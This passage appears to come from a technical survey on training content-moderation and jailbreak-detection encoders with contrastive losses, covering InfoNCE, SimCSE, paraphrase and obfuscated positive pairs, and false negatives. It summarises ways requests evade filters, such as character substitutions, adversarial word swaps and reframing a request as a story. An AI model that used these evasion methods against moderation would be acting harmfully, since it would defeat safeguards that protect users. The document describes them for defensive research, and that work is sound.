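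*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) therefore describes the bound as loose whenever the true mutual information exceeds log K, which it considers likely for inputs as rich as photographs. A powerful enough network should then bring the estimate close to log K after a few passes through the data, according to *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that existing lower bounds all degrade when the mutual information is large, with either high bias or high variance, so switching estimators doesn't easily solve the problem.

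The cap limits how much information the loss can be used to prove an embedding contains, and the embedding may well contain more. In van den Oord and colleagues' derivation, the ideal score doesn't depend on the number of negatives, so an encoder can still learn fine distinctions from many small batches.

Mutual information is also a doubtful explanation of why contrastive training works. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that maximising a tighter bound can produce worse embeddings. This can happen because a smooth invertible transformation of the embedding space leaves mutual information unchanged but can ruin the distances and boundaries that moderation rules depend on.

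In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, as in the earlier one with coloured backgrounds, the encoder kept what the two members of each positive pair had in common. Both came from the same recording, and so from the same speaker. Although training used no speaker labels, a linear classifier applied to the resulting vectors identified which of 251 people was talking 97.4% of the time. Accuracy in identifying the 41 speech sounds was 64.6%.

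### Alignment, uniformity and collapse

A more useful account of the loss comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They describe embeddings of length 1 by two quantities, both of which should be low:

- Alignment: E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖², the average squared distance between partners.
- Uniformity: log E exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), where x and y are two randomly chosen texts. It is low when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

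The baking questions with a similarity of 0.96 contribute 0.08 to the alignment figure. If an encoder gives every text the same vector, all distances are zero and the uniformity figure is log 1 = 0, its worst value. If the vectors are all at right angles to one another, the squared distances are 2 and the uniformity figure is log e⁻⁴ = −4.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, InfoNCE minus log M approaches

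−(1/τ) E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E log E exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)/τ)

where x⁻ is a random text. The first term is lowest when partners have identical vectors. The second is lowest when the vectors are spread uniformly, if the encoder can achieve that at all. With a finite training set it can't achieve both perfectly, because identical vectors for all versions of a text leave only finitely many points on the sphere.

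The second term rules out collapse. A collapsed encoder gives all 2N − 1 candidates the same similarity, so it does no better than chance and its loss is log(2N − 1), which is 1.10 for the two-request batch and 4.84 for a batch of 64. Wang and Isola trained image encoders directly on a weighted sum of alignment and uniformity, and when alignment had far too much weight, every image got the same vector. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) divides methods without negatives into those that prevent collapse through the architecture and an asymmetry in training, and those that add an explicit penalty.

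Alignment measures how well the invariance condition holds on average. Uniformity is a weaker counterpart of separation. It measures how evenly the whole set of vectors is spread, so it would barely change if two particular intents had overlapping embeddings. An encoder could have excellent uniformity and still place a harmful request next to a harmless one that resembles it.

The experiments support the account better for images than for text. On images, encoders trained directly on alignment and uniformity did as well as those trained with InfoNCE, or slightly better. For text, Wang and Isola used neighbouring sentences from books as positive pairs and tested the embeddings on classifying the sentiment of reviews. InfoNCE reached 77.5% accuracy on film reviews and 83.9% on product reviews, compared with 73.8% and 81.0% for direct training. Alignment and uniformity still correlated with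 accuracy across the 108 text encoders, so they are useful diagnostics, but on text they don't seem to capture everything the loss does.

### Batch size

In SimCLR the negatives come from the current batch, so it needs large batches to get many of them. Earlier methods drew negatives from a memory bank of stored vectors, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that SimCLR is easier to implement without one. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 to 8,192 images, and the largest gave each positive pair 16,382 negatives. Large batches helped most when training was short, and the gap between batch sizes shrank or disappeared with longer training.

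With more negatives in the batch, the encoder has to make finer distinctions to keep the loss low. Suppose an encoder recognises only the kind of request, there are 1,000 equally common kinds, and all requests of one kind get the same vector. Suppose also that vectors of other kinds are far enough away to add almost nothing to the loss. A batch of 64 contains another request of the anchor's kind about 6% of the time. The anchor's partner then scores the same as both views of that request, and the loss is log 3. The average loss is only about 0.07, so training hardly penalises the encoder for confusing a question about bread with one about scones. A batch of 4,096 contains about four other requests of the anchor's kind, and the average loss is about 2.1. However, a bigger batch also makes it more likely that some of those requests share the anchor's intent. Deliberately chosen hard negatives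 can provide the same fine comparisons in a small batch.

Gao and colleagues found that their sentence encoders were not sensitive to batch size between 64 and 512 if they adjusted the learning rate. They suggest this is because they started from a pretrained language model. Developers of moderation encoders normally do the same, so SimCLR's batch sizes are probably a poor guide for them.

### Why developers drop the projection head

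After training, developers usually throw away the head g and keep the encoder's output h. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training with a nonlinear head improved ImageNet accuracy by more than 10% over training without one, but h was still more than 10% better than the head's output z.

They conjectured that the loss makes z discard whatever differs between views, including information that a later task may need, while h can keep it. To test this, they trained small networks to identify from each vector how a picture had been altered. Accuracy at identifying which of four rotations had been applied was 67.6% from h and 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%. Accuracy at detecting added noise was 99.5% from h and 59.6% from z, where chance is 50%. The results fit the conjecture, although *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) still calls the theoretical understanding of the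 head quite limited.

This finding has the opposite implication for a moderation encoder. Chen and colleagues wanted general-purpose features, and a picture's rotation might matter for some later task. A moderation encoder is meant to ignore wording, and discarding the projection head removes the layer where that invariance is strongest. How much this harms detection depends on the decision rule applied to h. Logistic regression can learn to give little weight to the directions in which h still records wording, but a rule based on plain cosine similarity, such as comparison with a library of stored cases, uses all directions without reweighting them.

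*TRACE*, which detects anomalous graphs by their distance from the nearest normal ones, avoids the mismatch by measuring distances in the space where the contrastive loss is computed. Gao and colleagues compared the options for sentences. Without labelled pairs, dropping the head after training scored 82.5, keeping it scored 81.7, and never having one scored 80.9. With labelled pairs, the three scores were within 0.4 of each other. The differences are small enough that a developer could reasonably test both h and z on reworded requests and keep whichever changes less without losing separation.

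### SimCSE and dropout

Altering a sentence is riskier than cropping a picture, because deleting or replacing one word can change the meaning. In the unsupervised version of SimCSE, Gao and colleagues leave the text unchanged and pass each sentence through the encoder twice with dropout on. Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal numbers (10% by default) to zero. The two passes give slightly different vectors, which form the positive pair. The loss compares each first-pass vector with all N second-pass vectors, so each anchor has N − 1 negatives, half as many as in SimCLR.

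SimCSE trained BERT, a widely used language encoder, on a million Wikipedia sentences, encoding each sentence twice with different random dropout to form a positive pair. The model's average correlation with human similarity ratings on seven test sets rose to 76.3, from 56.7 for averaged BERT vectors. On the development set, dropout alone scored 82.5, compared with 77.4 for replacing a word with a synonym and 75.9 for deleting a word.

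The comparison supports only a limited conclusion because the test sentences are clean English, and an encoder trained on altered text might do worse on them but better on altered text. The two sentences in a dropout pair also have identical wording, so nothing in the loss pulls different wordings together. This fits Gao and colleagues' measurements, in which the pretrained BERT vectors already had good alignment but were crowded into a narrow cone, and dropout training mainly spread them out while keeping the alignment steady. Unsupervised SimCSE seems to be good for making an encoder's cosine similarities meaningful but weak at teaching it new invariances.

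Removing the dropout noise lowered the score to 71.1, and using the same dropout mask for both passes lowered it to 43.6. Both changes make the two vectors in a positive pair identical, so their similarity is always 1 and contributes no gradient. The loss can then only push texts apart. The vectors kept spreading out, and sentences with the same meaning drifted away from one another. Gao and colleagues call this a representation collapse, but it differs from the collapse described above.

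The supervised version uses 314,000 sentence pairs in which people wrote the second sentence so that it must be true if the first is (entailment). It adds sentences that must be false if the first is true (contradiction) as hard negatives. Training on entailment pairs alone scored 84.9 on the development set, and adding the contradictions raised this to 86.2. Training on five million automatically generated paraphrases scored 78.7, lower than using dropout without paraphrases. Gao and colleagues think the entailment pairs did well because people wrote them and the two sentences share fewer words. But entailment runs in one direction. "She is baking rye bread" entails "She is making food", but not the reverse, and an encoder that learned to ignore the difference between them would be too coarse to tell requests apart.

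Better similarity scores brought little improvement in classification. Gao and colleagues also trained logistic regression on frozen embeddings for seven tasks, including sentiment and question type. Average accuracy was 85.8% with unsupervised SimCSE and 84.9% with plain averaged BERT vectors. On question type, arguably the task closest to intent, accuracy fell from 92.8% with BERT to 89.8% with SimCSE. A filter that compares new requests with stored cases might therefore gain much more from this training than one that uses a linear classifier, at least on ordinary text.

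### Combining the loss with a classifier

A moderation classifier also needs labels, so developers can use contrastive training as a separate first stage. They train the encoder on pairs, then either freeze it and fit a classifier on labelled requests, or fine-tune the whole network on those requests. Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with labels for 1% of ImageNet, a fine-tuned pretrained network had the right label among its top five guesses for 75.5% of images, compared with 48.4% for the same kind of network trained on labels alone. With all the labels, pretraining added at most about 2%. The drawback of fine-tuning here is that cross-entropy alone doesn't keep the embeddings of a request's different versions close together, so the encoder may start relying on shortcuts again.

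The other arrangement keeps both losses throughout:

L = L_classification + λ L_contrastive

*Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2021) follows this pattern. It pairs each clean text with an adversarially perturbed version, treats the rest of the batch as negatives, and trains on a weighted average of two classification losses and a SimCLR-style loss. For a moderation classifier, one training step could look like this:

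```
input: N requests x[1..N] with labels y[1..N], temperature τ, weight λ

for k = 1 to N:
    x'[k] = a rewording of x[k] with the same intent
    h[k]  = encoder(x[k])
    h'[k] = encoder(x'[k])
    p[k]  = classifier(h[k])         # probability of harm
    p'[k] = classifier(h'[k])
    z[k]  = head(h[k]),  rescaled to length 1
    z'[k] = head(h'[k]), rescaled to length 1

L_classification = average cross-entropy of all p[k] and p'[k] against y[k]
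L_contrastive    = average InfoNCE loss at temperature τ over all 2N anchors,
                   where z[k] and z'[k] are partners
L = L_classification + λ * L_contrastive

adjust encoder, classifier and head to lower L

after the last step: keep encoder and classifier, discard head
```

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training with reworded copies. The choice of λ depends on the batch size, because the InfoNCE loss of an encoder that can only guess grows with the batch. In a batch of 64 that loss is 4.84, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 for an uninformed classifier, so at λ = 1 the contrastive term would start out seven times as large as the classification term.

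The two terms can conflict, because cross-entropy only needs all harmful requests on one side of the boundary, while InfoNCE pushes apart every two requests in the batch, including two harmful ones. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for both, but a large λ can still lower accuracy on the labels, and a small one may leave the wordings scattered. Losses that use the labels to choose the pairs reduce this conflict. Gao and colleagues saw a mild trade-off of this kind when they added a word-prediction loss to SimCSE. At a weight of 0.1, average accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 85.8% to 86.2%, and the similarity score fell from 86.2 to 85.7.

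### Contrastive training and contrastive scoring

Some detectors are called contrastive because of how they score an input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) measures an input's relative proximity to the closest malicious examples to estimate how much more probable the input is under one class than the other. The two-prototype score described earlier is contrastive in the same sense.

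A distance-based score compares inputs in a representation without changing it. If an encoder places "How do I bake br3ad?" far from "How do I bake bread?", the score inherits the error. Training with InfoNCE on such pairs changes the encoder so that the two move closer. A system can use both methods. TRACE, for example, trains the space with a contrastive loss and then scores new inputs by their distances in it.

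## Positive pairs: paraphrases and obfuscated variants

The content–style theorem implies that the choice of positive pairs determines what an encoder learns to ignore. Training for intent invariance requires pairs with the same intent but different wording. The label-based pairing in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* doesn't guarantee such pairs, because it may never match two wordings of the same request.

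### What two views should share

Tian and colleagues proposed a general rule for choosing pairs in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). Under their InfoMin principle, two views should share as little information as possible, provided that each still contains everything the later task needs. *GIMM* (2023), a paper on contrastive learning for graphs, writes the principle as

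minimise I(V₁; V₂) subject to I(V₁; Y) = I(V₂; Y) = I(X; Y)

where X is the original input, V₁ and V₂ are the views, Y is what the task asks about, and I is mutual information. For an intent-invariant embedding, Y is the intent.

Suppose a request has one of four intents, is written in capitals or lower case, and is in English or Spanish, with every combination equally likely. The intent carries 2 bits of information, and the case and language carry 1 bit each. Two identical copies share all 4 bits, so an encoder can narrow down the right partner by case and language alone. If a program picks the case and language of the second copy at random, the two versions share only the 2 bits about intent, which is the optimum. If the program also replaces the intent with a random one in a quarter of the pairs, the versions share only about 1 bit, and the second no longer reliably reveals the intent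 of the first.

Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. For many common ways of making views, performance on the later task peaked when the views shared an intermediate amount of information. They also showed that the best views depend on the task. For example, training on pairs of English and Spanish versions of a text would suit a filter that should treat translations alike, but it would make an encoder bad at identifying a text's language.

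Nobody can compute these quantities for real requests, because nobody has a full list of intents or their probabilities. In practice, the principle means rewording each request as much as possible without changing its intent.

### Where the pairs come from

Each source of pairs teaches a different invariance.

| Source | Possible partner for "How do I bake bread?" | What the encoder learns to ignore | Typical failure |
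|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | "What's the way to make a loaf?" | Word choice and sentence structure | The paraphrase asks for something slightly different |
| Back-translation | "How does one bake bread?" | Small changes of phrasing | The text comes back unchanged, or with a wrong word |
| Character edits | "how do i BAKE br3ad" | Case, spacing, punctuation, spelling and look-alike characters | The edit produces another real word |
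| Change of framing | "Write a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to bake a loaf, step by step" | The scenario around the request | The new scene no longer calls for the same information |
| Perturbation computed during training | Often no readable text | Whatever the encoder currently reacts to most | The change matches nothing that people write |

Paraphrases from a language model are probably the most useful source of positive pairs for moderation, since they can change the whole structure of a sentence and are easy to produce. But they are usually fluent and correctly spelled, so they don't cover misspelled or disguised text. The quality of automatic paraphrases also varies. In the SimCSE experiments described earlier, a sentence encoder trained on five million of them performed worse than one trained with dropout alone.

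Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* lists it among earlier methods for making positive pairs, along with deleting or reordering words and taking neighbouring passages from one document. Short requests often come back unchanged, and the encoder learns nothing about wording from such pairs. Ambiguity in the middle language can also change a request's meaning. German uses "Teig" for both dough and batter, so "How long should pancake batter rest?" could come back as a question about dough.

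Character edits are the easiest source of positive pairs, because a short program can make any number of them and a reader can usually recover the original. But a single wrong letter can change the intent, as when "soup" becomes "soap" in "How do I make soup?", and a program that picks letters at random has no way to separate such edits from harmless typos.

Reframing puts a request into a story, a role or a set of instructions. It changes the wording most and also causes the most disputes about intent, since researchers disagree on whether a stated purpose is part of the intent. The scene in the table is a valid partner under the earlier test of what a full answer would contain, but a scene where the baker only daydreams while the loaf is in the oven is not.

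### Why one changed character can move an embedding

Character edits that look minor to a reader can change an encoder's input considerably. BERT, the encoder that SimCSE starts from, has a single token for "nature". *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of the misspelling "natuee", which becomes three tokens, "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where ## marks the continuation of a word. The tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. No combination of these three vectors approximates the vector for "nature", and "nat" has its own meaning, a supporter of a country's independence. Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself, since "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "s", whose vectors together approximate the word fairly well.

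The split also gives the damaged word more weight. The embedding is an average over tokens, so in a request of five one-token words, each word contributes a fifth. If one word breaks into three pieces, the request has seven tokens, and that word contributes three sevenths. The network's layers can partly correct for this using the surrounding words, but a short request has few of them.

*TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenisers, found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such noise. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split a word and its misspelled form more consistently.

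The irregularity of these splits complicates training on misspelled text. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, point out that the same edit, such as swapping two letters, can change the pieces of different words in very different ways. An encoder may therefore have no general pattern to learn and need to see many words in misspelled form. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) supports this for harmless search questions. Adding misspelled questions to the training data and using a contrastive loss worked better together than either did alone. But typos in words that were rare in the training data and important to the question remained the hardest to handle, and performance on them stayed well below that on clean questions. This weakness is a problem for moderation, where the intent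 of a request may depend on one rare word.

Ordinary contrastive training still leaves encoders sensitive to corrupted text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested nine contrastively trained sentence encoders on corrupted text, mainly by measuring how well their similarity scores still matched human ratings. An exponential curve adequately fit the decline under character noise. On such a curve, each equal increase in noise removes about the same share of the performance that noise can still destroy, so even a small amount of noise does some harm.

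Good performance on clean text also does not predict robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 language models on classifying harmless requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%. Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and Qwen2-7B-Instruct's by almost nine times as much. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

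### Models that read characters

Another remedy is to give up the fixed vocabulary. *CharacterBERT* (2020) builds each word's vector from its characters. On a medical inference task, it scored less than 1 F1 point above BERT on clean text and about 5 points above when 40% of the words in the test set were misspelled. Training on misspelled text made both models more robust, and CharacterBERT still scored higher.

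The best-known moderation system of this kind is a version of Perspective API, a public service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes text as a sequence of bytes. It forms candidate blocks of one to four bytes around each position, scores them, and averages them using the scores as weights. Training adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network. A changed letter therefore affects nearby blocks but can't change how the model divides the rest of the text.

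Lees and colleagues tested robustness by replacing between 0 and 50% of the letters in English comments with substitutes that a reader could still recognise. All the models had a similar ROC-AUC on clean comments and got worse as more letters were replaced, but the byte-level model did best at every rate above zero. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered fully, to a ROC-AUC of 0.860. The somewhat larger mT5-small, which has an ordinary tokeniser, reached 0.845, 0.021 below its earlier score on clean comments.

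Training on obfuscated text brought even the model with a tokeniser close to its clean score, and the architecture added another 0.015. But this recovery was easy because the replacements came from one fixed table of substitutes. Lees and colleagues say that their test doesn't represent the realistic range of attacks. They also trained on labels rather than with a contrastive loss, so the result supports only the use of obfuscated variants.

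Jigsaw put a larger version of the model into service for ten languages in December 2021. Guard models instead inherit the tokeniser of the language model they start from. Their developers can add obfuscated variants to the training data much more easily than they can change how the model divides text. One alternative is a model that reads text as an image and so has no vocabulary of word pieces. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tests how robust such models are to typos.

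### Three early studies of perturbed pairs

At each training step, a developer can compute an alteration that the current encoder handles badly, instead of preparing rewordings in advance. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, from 2021, does this without changing any words. The method shifts every number in the encoder's table of token vectors by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the classification loss, and encodes the text again with the altered table. The original and altered encodings form the positive pair, but the altered one doesn't correspond to any real text because the shifted vectors no longer match actual tokens.

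The study measured the benefit on seven language-understanding tasks and on three collections of harmless requests to assistants and banks, sorted into 64 to 150 intents. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, averaged 88.1 on the seven tasks with ordinary fine-tuning, 88.9 with training on perturbed examples, and 89.4 with the contrastive loss as well. The most informative test on the requests used a difficult subset whose wording differed most from the training examples of the same intent. Average accuracy on this subset rose from 88.1% to 88.8% with perturbed examples and to 90.1% with the contrastive loss.

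None of the test texts were perturbed, so the study doesn't show robustness to perturbations, whether of the types used in training or new ones. The gain on the difficult subset is modest evidence that the contrastive loss helps with unfamiliar wordings of familiar intents, but those requests came from ordinary test data and weren't written to evade a classifier.

*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) extended the idea to real words and removed the need for labels. The method makes two views of a text by replacing words at random. It makes a third by finding the words to which the contrastive loss is most sensitive and replacing them with substitutes proposed by a language model. Training pulls all three views together. Wu and Yeung then froze the encoder and trained a classifier on its embeddings to sort news articles into four topics. They tested it while one of two automated attacks, TextFooler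 or BERT-Attack, replaced words in the articles to cause errors. The table gives the accuracy of BERT in percent. The BERT-Attack figures are for the version that excludes antonyms as substitutes.

| Training | Clean text | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.3 | 16.6 | 41.7 |
| Contrastive, two random views | 92.5 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| Contrastive, three random views | 92.7 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
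| SCAT | 92.2 | 45.1 | 58.7 |
| Contrastive, synonym views (one run) | 89.4 | 63.4 | 30.2 |

Contrastive training clearly helped under both attacks, but it lowered scores on clean text by about three points. The specially computed third view helped much less. A random third view did almost as well under TextFooler, and it did better than SCAT when BERT-Attack could also use antonyms (41.9% against 31.7%).

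For the last row, Wu and Yeung made training pairs by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary. TextFooler also replaces words with synonyms, and accuracy under it was far higher than with any other training. Under BERT-Attack, however, accuracy was lower than with labels alone. The encoder had learned to ignore the dictionary's substitutions, but not changes of wording in general. Synonym pairs did even worse for a network without pretraining, which reached only 34.0% accuracy on clean text, compared with 84.6% for random replacement. Wu and Yeung suspect that the two synonym views were too similar for the network to learn much from matching them, as the InfoMin principle would predict.

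SCAT's training and test perturbations came from different programs, but all of them replace words. The study therefore provides no evidence about typos, look-alike characters or whole-sentence paraphrases.

Two of its side experiments matter for moderation. In one run, fine-tuning the whole network on labels after the contrastive stage, instead of freezing the encoder, raised accuracy on clean text from 91.7% to 95.4% but cut accuracy under TextFooler from 43.8% to 21.5%. This confirms the earlier concern that cross-entropy alone can undo the invariance. In the other experiment, Wu and Yeung gave ordinary BERT labelled examples of TextFooler's altered texts, which raised its accuracy under that attack from 16.6% to 29.0%. SCAT with a frozen encoder reached 43.8% without those examples, and 50.0% when they were added to the data used to fit its classifier. Part of SCAT's advantage may come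 from freezing the encoder, because the ordinary BERT was fine-tuned throughout.

The third study, *HateProof* (2023), is the closest to moderation and the least encouraging. Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues studied detectors of hateful memes, which combine an image with text, and added a SimCLR-style loss to the classification loss. To create positive pairs, they altered the text by changing its case, introducing typos or substituting similar characters, and the image by blurring it, adding noise, flipping it or changing its colours.

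They then tested the detector on nine kinds of modified memes from three datasets. Adding the contrastive loss lowered the average F1 score on these memes for all three datasets, by 7.78%, 0.06% and 1.37%. A separate method, which adds small perturbations to the detector's internal features, raised the average on two datasets, by 2.27% and 0.48%. Averaging the two methods' predictions raised it on the same two datasets by 2.52% and 0.85%. None of these approaches raised the average on the third dataset, which had very low-quality images.

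Only some of the test modifications, such as a newspaper-print effect, were absent from training, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe all of them as unseen. Blur and noise appeared in both training and testing, but in different forms. The test altered text only through the image, for example by blurring the area that contained it, so that the program that reads text from images made mistakes. It did not include the typos and look-alike characters used in the training pairs. The result provides little evidence about text encoders, but it shows that adding a contrastive loss can make a detector worse if the training pairs don't match the alterations it will encounter.

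### Checking that the intent survived

The earlier analysis of InfoNCE's ideal score gives a rough estimate of the damage that pairs with a changed intent can do. Suppose again that there are 1,000 equally common intents, and that a faulty paraphraser turns 5% of the questions about getting dough to rise into questions about stopping it from rising, and vice versa. For an anchor about getting dough to rise, texts with the same intent occur as partners 950 times as often as chance would predict, and texts with the opposite intent 50 times as often. The ideal score is then only 19 times as high for the right intent as for the opposite one. At a temperature of 0.1, this corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of 0.1 × log 19, or about 0.29. Even if all questions about getting dough to rise had identical vectors, the opposite question would have a similarity of about 0.71 to them. With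 20% faulty pairs, the difference shrinks to 0.14.

Developers can have people check the pairs. Kurita and colleagues did this to test whether readers still found their altered comments toxic. Ten participants gave 800 ratings of 200 comments in original and altered form, and nobody saw both forms of the same comment. The original received the higher toxicity rating 14% of the time, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. This supports the method of alteration as a whole, but it doesn't identify the individual pairs in which the alteration failed, and developers have to decide whether each pair belongs in the training data.

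For large datasets that decision usually has to come from a model. The obvious check is to accept a paraphrase if an existing encoder gives it a high similarity to the original. This fails in both directions, as one example shows. Take the imaginary filter that must flag cooking instructions, the request "How do I bake rye bread at home?", and two candidate paraphrases:

- A: "What should I know about rye bread baked at home?"
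- B: "Give me the steps for a homemade loaf, using rye."

Candidate A repeats most of the original's words and stays on its topic, so an encoder could easily give it the higher similarity. But a full answer to A might cover taste, nutrition and shelf life without giving any instructions, while a full answer to the original has to contain a recipe. The developer should reject A because, as a positive pair, it would pull a request that the filter must flag toward one that it must pass. B shares fewer words with the original but calls for the same recipe, so it belongs in the training set. A similarity threshold that removed B would remove the pairs from which the encoder can learn the most.

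A better check is to have a separate model describe what each text requests, or what a full answer would contain, and then compare the two descriptions. The check should run in both directions, because a paraphrase can add a demand as well as drop one. Candidate A shows the error to expect most often with harmful requests. A language model trained to refuse such requests may tone one down when asked to rephrase it, so the faulty pairs could be concentrated among the harmful requests, where they do the most damage. People should therefore check a separate sample of the harmful pairs as well as a sample of the whole dataset.

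A set of generated texts can also be flawed even if most of them are acceptable. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which generates toxic comments for training classifiers, describes two such problems: semantic drift, where the texts move away from the intended meaning, and mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing the same few kinds of text. To counter them, it uses neutral texts from a language model as a reference and gives less weight to examples that don't look like natural language. That weighting would be risky for obfuscated variants, which are deliberately unnatural.

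*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that generated rewordings may also be less diverse than people's own, even when their vocabulary varies, though the study didn't examine paraphrases of requests. It compared how writing by people and by language models changes over a series of texts. In 68 to 80% of the matched comparisons, the human texts changed more in meaning and in cognitive and emotional style, while the language models' texts usually changed more in vocabulary.

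An encoder can also use that style as a shortcut. Suppose eight generators each supply both views for an eighth of the requests. In a batch of 64, an encoder that recognises only the generator narrows the 127 candidates to about 17, which lowers the loss from 4.84 to about 2.8 without any information about intent. If a single generator writes every view, style doesn't help the encoder find the partner, but the encoder gets no training on how people write. If a developer paraphrases only the harmful requests, a classifier can learn to treat the generator's style as a sign of harm.

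Developers can reduce these risks by taking the two views of a request from different sources, such as a person's wording and a model's paraphrase, and by applying every source equally to harmful and harmless requests. Mixing sources also limits the narrow fit that SCAT's synonym pairs produced, and developers can test for that fit by holding one source out of training.

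## Negative pairs: unrelated requests, false negatives and harmless look-alikes

An encoder learns which differences to ignore from positive pairs and which to keep from negative pairs. In SimCLR-style training, every other request in the batch serves as a negative, so nobody selects them. These in-batch negatives add little computation because the encoder computes their vectors anyway. However, the loss treats separate entries in the training set as different requests even when they have the same intent.

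### How often a batch contains false negative pairs

If the training requests have 500 equally common intents and each batch holds 256 requests, each of the other 255 requests has a 499/500 chance of differing in intent from the anchor. The chance that all of them differ is (499/500)²⁵⁵, or 0.60, so about 40% of the time at least one has the same intent as the anchor. About 65 of the batch's 32,640 pairs of requests share an intent.

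Uneven data makes this worse for the common intents. If 5% of the requests share one intent, an average batch contains about 13 other requests with the same intent as an anchor from that group. A training set built from many variants of a few known harmful requests would have this problem.

Even a few false negatives can seriously harm training, because InfoNCE pushes hardest on the closest negatives. For example, an anchor might have 100 negatives, two of which share its intent and have a similarity of 0.8 to it, while the other 98 have a similarity of 0. The two false negatives then receive 9% of the total push at a temperature of τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1.

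### Class collision

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, worked out what such accidents cost. In their model every text belongs to a hidden class, which here would be an intent. A positive pair is two random texts from one class, and a negative is a random text from the whole collection. With one negative per anchor, the expected loss is

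L = q · L_same + (1 − q) · L_different

where q is the chance that two random texts share a class, or 1 in 500 in the example. L_same is the average loss when the negative comes from the anchor's own class, an event called class collision. Partner and negative are then random texts from the same class, so no encoder can do better on average than guessing between them. This part of the loss never disappears, however good the encoder is.

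It also grows if the vectors within a class are spread out, so training can reject an encoder that separates the classes well but scatters the members of each. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a useless encoder that gives every text the same vector has a lower loss than a scattered one that would allow a perfect linear classifier.

With k negatives and C equally common classes, the weight on this spread is about k/C as long as k is much smaller than C. In a batch of 256 requests, each anchor has 510 negatives for only 500 intents. Arora and colleagues warn that in this range, frequent collisions can stop training from finding the best encoder. They tested their account on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class. With 8 negatives per anchor, collisions were rare, and using each article's average vector to classify sentences picked the right article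 out of ten 87.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a network trained on labels. Adding more negatives stopped helping after a point.

*Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) disputes that collisions are the cause. In the same model, if classes don't overlap, the encoder with the lowest loss gives all texts in a class the same vector. If the classes are also equally common, this encoder's accuracy doesn't fall as negatives are added. The paper suggests that any harm comes from limited data, the network's architecture or the training procedure, but acknowledges that its assumptions are restrictive.

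Both analyses assume that the partner is a random text with the anchor's intent, which is rarely true. Suppose "How do I bake bread?" and "Method for a homemade loaf, please" are separate entries, and a program paraphrases each one. The two entries are sometimes negatives for each other but never partners. A paraphrase usually keeps some details of its source, so the encoder can lower the loss by storing those details and separating the entries. The push from false negatives is then a real error in the training signal, and more data doesn't remove it.

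The direct way to avoid false negatives is to exclude negatives that share the anchor's intent, which requires intent labels. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) shows that its theoretical results hold, with minor changes, whether training allows negatives from the anchor's own class (collisions) or draws them only from other classes.

### The debiased loss

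Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives without labels. If a share q of all requests has the anchor's intent, then the average of any quantity over random requests is q times its average over requests with that intent plus (1 − q) times its average over the rest. Rearranging this gives an estimate for the true negatives alone. Let P be exp(sim/τ) for the partner, and let A be the average of exp(sim/τ) over the N in-batch negatives. The corrected average is

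G = max{ (A − qP) / (1 − q), exp(−1/τ) }

and the loss becomes

ℓ = −log [ P / (P + N·G) ]

Subtracting qP corrects for what the false negatives probably added to A, using the partner as a stand-in for them. The second entry in the braces is the lowest value exp(sim/τ) can take, and it keeps G from becoming negative.

In the example with 100 negatives, let τ = 0.5 and q = 0.02. The exponentials for the partner and the two false negatives are each 4.95, and those for the other 98 negatives are each 1. The plain average A is 1.079. Subtracting 0.02 × 4.95 and dividing by 0.98 gives 1.00, the average over the true negatives.

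The correction doesn't identify the false negatives, so the loss still pushes both of them away from the anchor and compensates by pulling the partner harder. The net pull toward the anchor, summed over the partner and the two false negatives, rises from 1.74 to 1.91, the value it would have if every negative were genuine. Requests with the same intent therefore stay close together on average over many batches, even though the loss still pushes individual pairs apart.

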